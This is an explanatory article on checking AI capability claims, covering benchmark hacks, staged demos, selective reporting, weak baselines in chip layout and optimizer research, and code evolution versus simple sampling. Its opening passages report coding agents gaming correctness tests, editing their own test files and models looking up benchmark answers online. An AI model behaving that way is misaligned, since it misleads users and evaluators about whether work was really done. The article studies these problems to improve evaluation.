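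On average, the detector classed about 30% of the models' attempts as hacks. The correctness tests stopped some of these, but 18% of all attempts were hacks that passed. Most of those were too slow to reach the 95% mark, so only 1% to 5% of all attempts were hacks that would have earned full credit. Hacks therefore inflated scores by much less than 30%, but adjusting for them still dropped OpenAI's o3 from second place to sixth. GSO now shows a hack-adjusted score next to the ordinary one.

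One of the hacks shows why tests alone miss them. A data library can fetch rows much faster if their numbers are consecutive, so it has to check whether they are. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced the full check with one that checked only the first, middle and last numbers. A user who asked for rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4 would have received rows 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, but no test included such a case.

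An AI inspector makes mistakes too, and Shetty and Jain concede that the line between a clever shortcut and a hack can be surprisingly unclear. AI inspectors do seem to work on clear cases. In *EvilGenie* (2025), coding agents could see and edit their own test files. An AI judge caught the unambiguous cheating well, and hidden tests did little to improve detection.

### Staging and help: Devin and Cursor's browser

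A score at least comes with a rule for awarding it, but viewers of a video or showpiece project have to work out for themselves what counts as success, and they see only what the developers choose to show.

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer. One of its videos showed Devin taking on a paid job from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. The customer wanted to run an existing road damage detection program on a rented Amazon server, and asked for detailed instructions.

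Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared the Devin video with the job posting and repeated the work. He found that Devin had not delivered the instructions the customer asked for. Some of the errors Devin fixed on screen were in files it had created itself, so a viewer could easily mistake them for faults in the customer's code. Brown did the job in a little over half an hour, while timestamps in the video suggested Devin had taken hours.

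Devin did find its way around unfamiliar software and get the program running, which was unusual in early 2024. But the specific claim that it had completed a freelance job as the customer specified it fails.

Cognition had better evidence than the video. It ran Devin on 570 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, and reported that Devin solved 13.86% of them without help, against a previous best of 1.96%. The company picked the problems at random, so it was not showing only the successes. The result, about one in seven, also gives a much more modest impression of Devin's ability than the video does.

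Users can also check a demonstration's claims by trying the product on their own tasks. In January 2025 Hamel Husain, Isaac Flath and Johno Whitaker of the research company Answer.AI published *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, which lists all 20 tasks they tried with the coding agent. Devin succeeded at 3, failed at 14 and gave unclear results on 3. Twenty tasks chosen by one team can't establish a precise success rate, and coding agents have improved a great deal since. But because the list includes the failures, it is better evidence of what a customer could have expected at the time than any number of successful videos.

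Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, described a much larger project in January 2026. It had left hundreds of AI agents running for about a week to build a web browser, and they wrote more than a million lines of code. The chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote on X that the rendering engine, which turns a web page's code into a picture, was "from-scratch" and that the browser "kind of" worked.

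Cursor published the code, and developers soon tried to build it. One, who writes as embedding-shapes, reported that the current version did not compile, meaning that the computer could not turn it into a working program, and that none of the last 100 saved versions compiled cleanly either. Others looked at the list of outside components. The browser used existing libraries from Servo, an open-source browser engine, to read HTML and CSS, the languages that define a page's content and appearance. The list also included QuickJS, an existing engine for JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive.

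Wilson Lin, the Cursor engineer behind the project, replied that the agents had done far more than combine existing libraries, since they were developing the page layout, text rendering and a separate JavaScript engine within the project. Lin accepted that some core parts should not have come from outside and began to replace them. Within days, a version compiled. The programmer Simon Willison built it and found that it displayed real pages legibly, with obvious glitches. He took the glitches as a sign that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing browser.

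Cursor's agents produced a large program that could display web pages after some repairs, so critics who concluded that there was no browser at all went too far. The description "from scratch" was wrong for the parts that came from libraries. The line count was almost no evidence of quality, because agents can write millions of lines of broken or redundant code. The announcement lacked a version that anyone could build, with a list of the pages it displayed correctly and a note of which repairs people had made.

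Models can also get outside help on a benchmark without evaluators noticing. NIST describes how Scale AI, a model evaluation company, caught models looking up benchmark answers on the internet. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. In another case, coding agents that were supposed to fix a fault searched the project's history and found information about the project's later state.

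### Picking the best of many

A developer can run everything properly, score it honestly and still mislead people by reporting only the best result. Suppose a developer trains 10 variants of a model, each with a true score of 70 on some test. Measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, so about two thirds of them fall between 67 and 73. The developer tests each variant once and announces the highest score.

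For 10 independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The announced score will therefore average

70 + 1.54 × 3 ≈ 74.6,

which is 4.6 points too high. If the previous model also has a true score of 70 and the laboratory tested it only once, the new one will appear to be 4.6 points better on average, without any improvement at all. The error grows slowly with the number of variants. It averages 1.7 points for the best of 2, about 6 for the best of 27 and 7.5 for the best of 100.

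Testing the winner again on new questions removes this error, because the luck that made it the winner does not carry over. In the example, its expected score on the second test is 70.

Some of the winner's lead may be real, since variants differ in quality. If the true scores of the 10 variants also vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner's measured score will average about 6.5 points above the group mean, with half of that lead real and half due to luck. The laboratory can estimate how much of the lead is real by testing the winner again, while outsiders can use the number of variants to judge how suspicious to be of the first result.

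LMArena, a popular public ranking, rates AI models by having users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a rating that put one of them, Maverick, in second place. The rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, as a note in the announcement disclosed. The public could not download that version. LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". The released version came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

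Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena in the months before the release. Developers could publish only the result they liked and keep the others private. To show how much ratings can vary by chance, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models and got ratings 17 points apart.

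LMArena replied that it had publicly described its policy on private testing, that any developer could test privately, and that people benefit when developers release the variant users prefer. It also argued that the gain from picking the best variant is small and shrinks as new votes come in after release. New votes do reduce the part of the gain that comes from luck, because they work like a second test. They don't correct for a variant that is good at pleasing voters but no better at anything else, and they don't help if the company releases a different model from the one it tested.

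Maverick's fall from 2nd place to 32nd is also far too large to come mainly from picking the luckiest of 27 equally good variants, so most of it must come from differences between the two versions. For Llama 4, the most useful question was whether the model with the high rating was the one people could download.

### Questions to put to a demonstration

Sakana and Cursor looked bad partly because they had published enough for outsiders to find the faults. A company that shows only a video avoids this embarrassment, but it deserves no credit for that. The questions below apply to both kinds of announcement, and a claim stays unsupported until the developers or someone else answers them.

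| Question | Answer that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Did the system do the task as the customer or the benchmark set it? | The original wording of the task, next to everything the system delivered |
| How many attempts, tasks and variants lie behind the result? | A complete list that includes the failures, or results on tasks picked at random |
| Was the winner tested again after it was picked? | Its score on new questions, which nobody used to choose it |
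| What did people do during the run? | A full log with every human instruction, correction and restart |
| Which parts already existed? | A list of outside libraries, and of the files and websites the system could reach |
| Could a system score well without doing the work? | A do-nothing entry that fails the test, and a person's reading of the code behind the highest scores |
| Is the result physically possible? | A calculation of the shortest time the hardware would need |
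| Is this the version that people can use? | The same test, run by an outsider on the released version |

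## Testing the strength of the baseline: computer chip layout

Even when a score is reported honestly, it may show only that the new method beats a poor version of the old one. The third check is whether the researchers ran the old method as well as its own experts would have. Researchers seldom say that they handicapped the old method, but the usual handicaps leave signs in the paper.

| Weakness | How it tends to show in a paper |
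|---|---|
| The rival is an outdated version | The authors give no version number for the rival's software, or copy its score from a paper several years old |
| The rival runs on default settings | The authors describe a long search for their own method's settings and use "standard" ones for the rival |
| The rival gets less tuning | All methods share settings that the authors chose while developing the new one |
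| The strongest rival is missing | The results cover only methods of the same family, or leave out the tool that people in the field use at work |

These traces are reason for suspicion, but the only way to find out how much a handicap mattered is to rerun the experiment. Google and its critics have argued for years over such reruns in chip layout.

### Placing large blocks on a chip

A modern chip can contain millions of tiny logic cells and a few hundred much larger blocks, called macros, many of which are memory. Someone has to position every macro so that none overlap and the cells and wires still fit. A bad layout needs long wires, which waste power and delay signals.

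The true quality of a layout emerges only after commercial software has placed the small cells and routed the wires. That takes too long to repeat for every candidate, so layout programs minimise a quick estimate, the proxy cost. With the weights that Google's engineers recommended to outside testers, it is

proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

To estimate wirelength, the program draws the smallest rectangle around each set of connected components and adds its width and height. Components at (0, 0), (4, 1) and (2, 3) need a rectangle 4 wide and 3 high, so their estimate is 7. The program adds up these estimates and scales the total. Density measures how crowded the components are, and congestion measures how crowded the wires are.

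Google's method uses reinforcement learning. A neural network places the macros on a grid one at a time, and a simpler program positions clusters of small cells around them. The network receives a higher reward for a lower proxy cost, and over many layouts it learns which placements lead to higher rewards. It can also be trained on other chips first, which is called pre-training.

Simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, learns nothing from other chips. It starts with any complete layout and makes a small random change, such as swapping two macros. If the cost falls, it keeps the change. If the cost rises by Δ, it keeps the change with probability

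e^(−Δ/T)

where T, the "temperature", starts high and gradually falls. At T = 0.005, a change that raises the cost by 0.005 survives 37% of the time. At T = 0.001, it survives less than 1% of the time. Accepting some bad changes early lets the program escape from layouts that no single small change can improve, and rejecting nearly all of them later lets it settle.

How well simulated annealing works depends on which changes it is allowed to make, where it starts, how slowly the temperature falls and how many copies run. Researchers can therefore easily build a weak version by accident.

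### The original claim and the first rebuttals

In June 2021 Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that their method took under six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". Their main results covered five blocks of the TPU, Google's AI chip. They also reported that the method beat simulated annealing and RePlAce, an academic placement program. Google later named the method AlphaChip.

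A second team at Google tested the claim in a study called "Stronger Baselines". Markov, who co-wrote that study, explains in *The False Dawn* (2023) that the original annealing program could swap, shift and mirror macros but lacked two simple operations, "move" and "shuffle". The second team added them, along with a sensible starting layout, and gave both methods the same amount of computing power. Annealing then reached better proxy costs than reinforcement learning, and did so sooner.

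Google declined to publish the study. In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean report that an internal committee found its conclusions unsupported by its experiments. They add that simple scripts produced much better reinforcement-learning results than the study's, and that these also beat the stronger annealing. If they are right, the second team tested a weak version of the new method. Outsiders can't settle this because many of the chip blocks are proprietary. The dispute also led to accusations of misconduct, a dismissal and a lawsuit, but these don't show how strong the baselines were. *Nature* investigated the paper and upheld it in 2024 with an addendum.

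The first detailed assessment from outside Google came from Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, San Diego, who later extended it in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. They reconstructed parts missing from Google's public code, wrote their own annealing program and compared the two on publicly available chip designs. Annealing and a commercial tool from the software company Cadence generally did better than Google's code. On a small processor called Ariane, Google's code took 32 hours and Cadence's tool about three minutes. Kahng has a stake in the dispute because he is also a senior author of RePlAce, one of the programs Google had reported beating.

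Markov combined the two studies in his critique and also questioned the other baselines. RePlAce works best when it can move very many small components, but Google gave it cells already grouped into large clusters. The *Nature* paper did not describe the human designers' qualifications or how much effort they made, and it gave no results for commercial tools. These are fair criticisms of the original paper, though Markov is a party to the dispute.

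Markov also cites a 2023 research contest in macro placement in which the top six teams all used traditional optimisation. This result is weak evidence against AlphaChip because Google did not enter and the scoring penalised long running times.

### Google's reply

Goldie and colleagues object mainly that the San Diego team had run AlphaChip badly:

- The team did no pre-training, although learning from earlier chips is the method's main advantage. In Google's own test on Ariane, an untrained network needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in 6.
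- It used 26 programs to collect experience for the network, where Google had used 512, and 8 GPUs instead of 16.
- On at least four designs, it stopped before training had converged, meaning before the results had stopped improving.
- Its designs used 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing technology, while Google's blocks were below 7. Smaller numbers mean newer technology, in which wires become congested more easily.

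Checking whether critics ran the new method properly is as legitimate as checking the baseline, because a critic who runs the method badly learns little about it. But the San Diego team had some excuse for skipping pre-training. Google had not yet released a pre-trained network, and had stated in its instructions that training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than those in the paper.

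Goldie and colleagues also defend their choice of baselines. Before publication, they consulted Kahng about the right settings for RePlAce. Licences for commercial tools forbid publishing comparisons, but they describe an internal study from May 2020. For each of 20 TPU blocks, the responsible engineer ranked the layouts without knowing which method had produced them, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties.

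This study is Google's best evidence of an advantage, because the judges looked at final quality and did not know whose work they were ranking. Outsiders cannot see the layouts or check how well Google configured the commercial tools. The study compared AlphaChip only with people and commercial tools, so it does not show how AlphaChip compares with annealing.

### The updated assessment

The San Diego team reran its experiments to answer these objections, and a leading chip-design journal accepted the new paper in December 2025.

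| Google's objection | First assessment | Updated assessment |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | Trained from scratch | Also used the network that Google had pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks and released in 2024 |
| Too few experience collectors | 26 | 256 |
| Too few GPUs | 8 | 8, with the same batch size as in *Nature* |
| Training stopped too early | 200 rounds | Up to 400 rounds, with repeat runs after failures |
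| Old technology | 45 and 12 nanometres | 45, 12 and 7 nanometres |

The team still used fewer collectors and GPUs than the *Nature* paper, but it cites follow-up work in which Google reported that extra collectors speed up training without improving the outcome. Comparing results is a more direct check. On the one 7-nanometre test case Google has released, the San Diego team's run of pre-trained AlphaChip reached a proxy cost of 0.761, slightly better than the 0.787 from Google's published run. The team therefore seems to have run AlphaChip properly, at least on that design.

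It also strengthened the annealing. The program now runs eighty copies in parallel and, at nine points, replaces them all with duplicates of the best eight. This lowered the proxy cost by up to 26% compared with the team's earlier annealing, using a quarter of the processor threads. Compared with pre-trained AlphaChip, annealing's proxy cost was 17% lower on one 12-nanometre design but 6% higher on a 45-nanometre design.

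The main experiment covered three open designs, each in three technologies. Commercial software finished every layout, so the team could measure the wires and timing of the completed designs. The table gives three of the nine cases. The timing shortfall is the total time by which signals arrive late. Lower is better in every column.

| Design | Method | Proxy cost | Wire (metres) | Timing shortfall (nanoseconds) | Hours |
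|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 7 nm | AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.950 | 1.01 | 105 | 36 |
| | Annealing | 0.928 | 0.89 | 141 | 11 |
| | Cadence tool | 1.233 | 0.84 | 146 | 0.04 |
| | Human expert | 1.461 | 1.18 | 82 | under 12 |
| BlackParrot, 45 nm | AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 1,487 | 64 |
| | Annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 3,013 | 11 |
| | Cadence tool | 1.024 | 23.1 | 356 | 0.3 |
| | Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 322 | under 12 |
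| MemPool Group, 45 nm | AlphaChip, pre-trained | 1.108 | 112.5 | 32 | 91 |
| | Annealing | 1.175 | 115.2 | 6 | 12 |
| | Cadence tool | 1.581 | 102.9 | 1 | 2 |
| | Human expert | 1.715 | 107.6 | 12 | under 12 |

Annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six of the nine cases, and AlphaChip had the lowest in the other three, all versions of MemPool Group, the largest design. Annealing also needed less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip in seven cases, but by the team's count, AlphaChip had the smaller timing shortfall in six. Annealing is much cheaper to run. At the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues quote, the annealing run on BlackParrot would cost about $36, compared with about $2,100 for AlphaChip's.

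Cadence's tool used the least wire in eight of the nine cases. Goldie and colleagues had called it unfair to compare their method with commercial software released years later, so the San Diego team also tried the tool's 2019 version on the 7-nanometre Ariane. That version used 0.88 metres of wire, still less than AlphaChip's 1.01, although its timing was worse.

The team then doubled and quadrupled Google's released test case, Ariane. At every size, annealing's proxy cost was only about 1% to 2% lower than AlphaChip's, but its estimated wires were 12% to 14% shorter. On the largest version, with 532 macros, AlphaChip failed to converge from scratch but succeeded with Google's pre-trained network, which supports Google's view that pre-training matters. However, pre-training brought no clear gain in speed on the three versions, whereas Google had reported an eightfold gain.

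Proxy cost is also a poor predictor of chip quality. Among 30 AlphaChip layouts of the 7-nanometre Ariane, the rank correlation between proxy cost and final wirelength was 0.40, and between proxy cost and total timing shortfall it was 0.09, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Goldie and colleagues, replying to a similar result in the first assessment, say that weak correlations are normal in machine learning and that the team had excluded high-cost layouts, which can make a correlation look weaker. Even so, a narrow lead in proxy cost is weak evidence that either method produces a better finished chip.

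The updated paper left out a variant of AlphaChip that positions the small cells with DREAMPlace, a newer placement program. Google recommends this variant because it performs better. Cheng and colleagues excluded it because they were testing the claims in the 2021 *Nature* paper, not later combinations with other techniques. They tried it on three designs at a reviewer's request, but the reviewers later advised against including the results, so the team put them online instead. The journal paper therefore does not test the best version of AlphaChip available today. The team also could not repeat the original experiment, because Google has not released the TPU blocks.

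### What use in real chips proves

Google's other main argument is that it uses AlphaChip itself. Goldie and colleagues count 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in the next generation, Trillium, and 7 in Axion, a general-purpose processor. They say that AlphaChip's lead over human experts grew with each TPU generation, and that Google would be unlikely to risk a multi-billion-dollar project to make a research paper look good.

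This is strong evidence that AlphaChip can produce layouts good enough for demanding commercial chips, but much weaker evidence that it is better than the alternatives. A TPU would work just as well with an equally good layout from annealing or a commercial tool, and Google has not published a comparison with either for these blocks.

Markov speculates that Google may be using its own method out of loyalty, on blocks that do not limit the chip's speed. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd and say it took them a long time to win the TPU team's trust. Markov's other suggestion, that Google's engineers revise the same blocks many times and so benefit from pre-training, seems more plausible, because pre-training on earlier versions of the same design appears to help most. AlphaChip could then be very useful inside Google and still do poorly on unfamiliar public designs.

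The public evidence does not support the general claim that AlphaChip beats well-run older methods, and on the designs outsiders can test, the claim is mostly false for wirelength and cost. Whether AlphaChip is better on Google's own blocks remains open. Google could settle that by releasing a few old TPU blocks and letting specialists in annealing and commercial tools try to beat AlphaChip's layouts.

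### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

Researchers have counted how often this happens in another field, fluid simulation. Engineers simulate air and water with numerical methods, which divide space into cells and time into steps. Many papers claim that a neural network gives the same answers much faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, examined 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method on fluid-related equations, and judged that 60 of them (79%) had used a weak baseline.

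They applied two rules. The first is to compare both methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Numerical methods can trade accuracy for speed, so it is unfair to compare the speed of a rough neural network with that of a very precise simulation. In a two-dimensional simulation, halving the number of cells along each side and doubling the time step cuts the work to about an eighth. Doing this three times makes the simulation about 500 times faster without machine learning. The second rule is to use a numerical method that is efficient for the equation in question.

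McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. The standard method performed better in seven. One network that had been 24 times faster than the original baseline was 10 times slower than the stronger one. Two others that had seemed about 1,000 times faster were still 7 times faster, a useful gain but far smaller than the original comparison suggested. The seven-in-ten result can't be applied to the whole field, because they didn't choose the papers at random but concentrated on highly cited work and simple problems.

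Abstracts also rarely mention negative results. In a random sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones.

### Training methods that shrank when researchers tuned the rival

Weak baselines also affect claims about how fast AI is improving. An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training, and a better one could save a large share of the computing. Researchers have claimed that several newer optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual baseline.

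*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that many of these comparisons had used a poorly tuned AdamW. One popular set of settings came from GPT-3, a 2020 language model. On a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as many of those advertised.

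They then tuned AdamW and ten rival optimizers separately, changing one setting at a time until nothing improved much. They measured each rival's speedup by how much more data AdamW would need to reach the same loss, a measure of prediction error. If a rival needs 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 14 billion, the speedup is 1.4. No rival exceeded 1.4 on models of up to about 500 million parameters, and at 1.2 billion parameters the highest speedup was only about 1.1.

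Giving every optimizer the same settings would not have been fairer. Weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large, worked best at about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and about 0.1 for AdamW.

The shrinkage at larger sizes is less certain. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found that three newer optimizers, including Muon, stayed about 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Tuning large models directly takes too much compute, so researchers extrapolate settings from small ones. When Qiu and colleagues extrapolated badly, the advantage quickly vanished. Wen and colleagues also extrapolated, and the full search they report as a check at 1.2 billion parameters was for AdamW, so the shrinkage they found could partly reflect a less well-tuned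 Muon.

Qiu and colleagues point out that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in estimated compute, so slightly wrong settings can create or erase a 1.4-fold speedup.

Later work has not identified a single best optimizer. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixing the overall size of the weights and of their updates, a technique it calls Hyperball, makes Muon 20% to 30% faster than baselines with ordinary weight decay. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) reproduces Hyperball's training behaviour by changing only how Muon's learning rate varies over time, which suggests that the gain may come from the learning rate. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026), the best optimizer changes with the amount of data the model processes before each update, even after separate tuning.

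Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, ran 13 entries on nine training tasks, and each entry had to use the same settings on every task. A variant of AdamW came first, and the runner-up was in effect a very well-tuned AdamW. Muon came sixth but rose to first when the organisers made the targets 12% easier, because it had narrowly missed several of them.

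LAMB, an optimizer for training on very large batches, is an earlier example of the problem. It was known partly for beating Adam, AdamW's predecessor. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) reports that a tuned Adam reached a lower loss than LAMB on the same language task, 1.277 against 1.342.

Forecasters often express algorithmic progress as the reduction in compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If they estimate this by multiplying the speedups in published papers, weak baselines quickly inflate the result. Three advertised 2x speedups multiply to 8x, but if each is really 1.1x, the total is 1.33x. Multiplying may be wrong even when every figure is right, because a developer who switches from AdamW to Muon cannot also get the gain from switching to a different optimizer.

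The error is easier to picture when speedups are converted into time. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, a real doubling from a new optimizer would equal a year of progress, a 1.4-fold speedup about six months, and a 1.1-fold speedup about seven weeks.

Tuning AdamW also produces a real gain, but a laboratory that already tunes its models carefully cannot get that gain again by switching optimizers. Forecasters can avoid much of this problem by comparing complete, well-tuned training runs from different years, because the total saving then does not depend on the baselines used in individual papers.

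## Matching budgets and isolating the new part: program search and agents

A well-tuned baseline can still lose because it was given less compute. The fourth check is to give both sides the same compute budget, then remove the new part and see how much of the result remains. The two steps belong together because adding a new part often adds compute too. For example, five AI agents that discuss a problem make many more calls to a language model than one agent does, so a better answer could come from the discussion or just from the extra calls.

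### Choosing the budget

Researchers comparing two systems can match their budgets in money, attempts, elapsed time or tokens, and "tokens" can mean everything a model reads and writes or only its reasoning. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six such budgets, including calls to outside tools. Two different systems can rarely match on all six, so the paper asks researchers to declare, before they look at the results, which ones they will match.

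The choice of measure can reverse the ranking. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) compares a single agent with a multi-agent system at analysing failed software tests. The single agent used more tokens in total, but most of the extra tokens were cached input, which is cheap because the model has already processed the same text. The single agent cost about half as much per report and took about 40 seconds, compared with 130 for the multi-agent system.

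The result can also depend on the size of the budget. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave one agent and several multi-agent designs the same number of reasoning tokens for questions that require linking several facts. With 100 tokens, a debate between agents averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%. With 1,000 tokens, the debate averaged 38.8% and the single agent 41.8%. Tran and Kiela give little weight to the 100-token result because that budget is too small for either design to reason usefully.

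A sensible choice is to match the resource that is scarce for the method's users, such as money for a company that answers millions of questions or time for a contestant with a deadline.

A comparison can be informative even if the budgets are not exactly equal. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule depends on which side used more. If the baseline used no more than the new system and did at least as well, the new system has shown no advantage. If the new system won, the win counts only if the baseline used at least as much. If the winner used more, or its budget is unknown, the comparison is inconclusive about the method.

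### How code evolution works

Code evolution uses a language model to search for good computer programs. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, used it to improve on the best known results for several mathematical problems. One problem is to place 26 non-overlapping circles inside a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A candidate program outputs the centres and radii, and a few lines of code check that the circles fit, then add up the radii.

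The search runs in a loop:

1. The system picks one or more earlier programs from an archive, favouring high scores but also variety.
2. It puts them into a prompt and asks a language model for a better version.
3. It runs the new program, scores the output and adds the program to the archive.
4. It repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

Real systems add many refinements, such as separate populations that evolve in parallel and a mix of cheap and expensive language models. AlphaEvolve raised the best known sum of radii from 2.634 to 2.63586. Anyone with the list of circles can verify this, so the capability claim is secure. Testing the attribution claim, that the evolutionary machinery makes the difference, requires a comparison with the same language model working without that machinery.

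Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, ran that comparison with two baselines. The first, independent sampling, sends the language model the same prompt 2,000 times and keeps the best program. The second, conditioned sampling, starts with 20 programs. For each new program, it adds to the prompt three programs from the previous round, with their scores. It picks these three at random from those that ran without errors, regardless of score, and starts over after ten rounds. If breeding from the best programs is important, both baselines should do clearly worse than code evolution.

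### Nine problems at 20 dollars each

AlphaEvolve is not public, so the direct comparison was with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI, which also built the AI CUDA Engineer. Every method had a budget of $20 per problem and used Google's Gemini 2.5 models.

They also got the same prompts, with little expert advice, because advice can determine the result. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains hints about good circle packings, but in only one of three runs without the hints. The same hints made both baselines worse, perhaps because the hints were written to correct ShinkaEvolve's usual mistakes.

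The table adds the best results from before AlphaEvolve.

| Problem (better direction) | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.5098 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
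| Erdős minimum overlap (lower) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance (lower) | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
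| Circle packing (higher) | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Conditioned sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems and tied with it on two. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. Giving each method the same number of hours would have favoured the baselines even more, because they took one to three hours per problem and ShinkaEvolve took about ten.

Gideoni and colleagues took steps to give ShinkaEvolve a fair run. They adjusted some of its settings because it was not competitive at its defaults, and Robert Lange, ShinkaEvolve's lead author, helped with the runs. Risi, a member of the team, works at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve, so the team had no obvious reason to want it to lose. The main weakness of the comparison is that their budget allowed only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and a second run might have reversed some of the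 close results.

The first version of this work, *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution* by Gideoni, Tang and colleagues, reported that random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the nine problems, twice as many as independent sampling did in the later version. Both versions found simple methods competitive, but the exact count evidently depends on the set-up.

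### Changing the problem instead of the search

If different search methods end up with similar results, something other than the method must be setting the limit. Gideoni and colleagues suspected that it was the way people had formulated the problems, and tested this on the uncertainty inequality. This inequality limits how close to zero a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves, can both stop being negative. Mathematicians had looked for good examples by adding up four standard building blocks in different proportions. All the methods in the table searched among these same combinations, and all improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521.

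The researchers then allowed eight building blocks and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With these changes, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines each reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. The changes improved the bound by 0.0039, roughly twenty times as much as the earlier searches had.

Restricting a problem had the opposite effect. When the researchers limited each circle's radius to 0.1, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines got the same sum of radii, 2.514. Similar restrictions on two other problems also left the three methods equal or almost equal.

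People designed these formulations, so they may deserve part of the credit for a discovery. But the evidence comes from only four of the nine problems, and the methods still differ noticeably on some of the others.

### How much this says about AlphaEvolve

Conditioned sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four problems. Nobody outside Google knows AlphaEvolve's budget, but Gideoni and colleagues think it was probably much higher than $20 and that AlphaEvolve's prompts contained more expert knowledge. If so, these results are good evidence that AlphaEvolve's machinery was unnecessary for those problems.

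AlphaEvolve did better on the other five problems, where the baseline also fell short of the record from before AlphaEvolve. The largest gap is in the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one, here in 11-dimensional space. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, while both baselines reached 438. The language models usually tried to build an arrangement from scratch instead of extending a known one, which may explain part of the gap. AlphaEvolve's lead could come from better search, more money, better hints or a better starting point, and there is no way to tell without its budget and prompts.

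Larger budgets may not give the complex systems an advantage. Gideoni and colleagues cite later work by Tsoukalas and others in which a very simple pipeline rivalled AlphaEvolve at finding proofs, with hundreds of dollars spent per experiment. This is some evidence that the pattern is not limited to $20 runs, though finding proofs is a different task from improving bounds.

The study therefore weakens the claim that elaborate search procedures are responsible for the results. If anything, it supports the claim that language models can find new mathematical results, since a model with almost no search procedure around it beat four earlier records for $20 each.

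### Competitions and automatically designed scaffolds

The same paper tests the baselines under other kinds of budget. On ten difficult optimisation problems, ShinkaEvolve and the baselines could each write 50 programs per problem, and both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

In ten machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, the two baselines were compared with AIDE, a code evolution system built for such competitions. The limit was 24 hours on one GPU. Conditioned sampling beat AIDE in six competitions, and independent sampling beat it in two. AIDE and conditioned sampling each beat the median human entrant in eight. Some of the machinery in code evolution systems is clearly useful, because first attempts almost never worked and the baselines needed an added loop that sends error messages back to the language model until the program runs.

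The least favorable result for automated design concerns scaffolds, the programs around a language model that give it tools, call it repeatedly or combine its answers. Several systems use one language model to write scaffolds for another, test each scaffold on a set of questions and keep the best. Testing a scaffold typically costs $1 to $10, far more than writing it, so the number of tests is the natural measure of budget.

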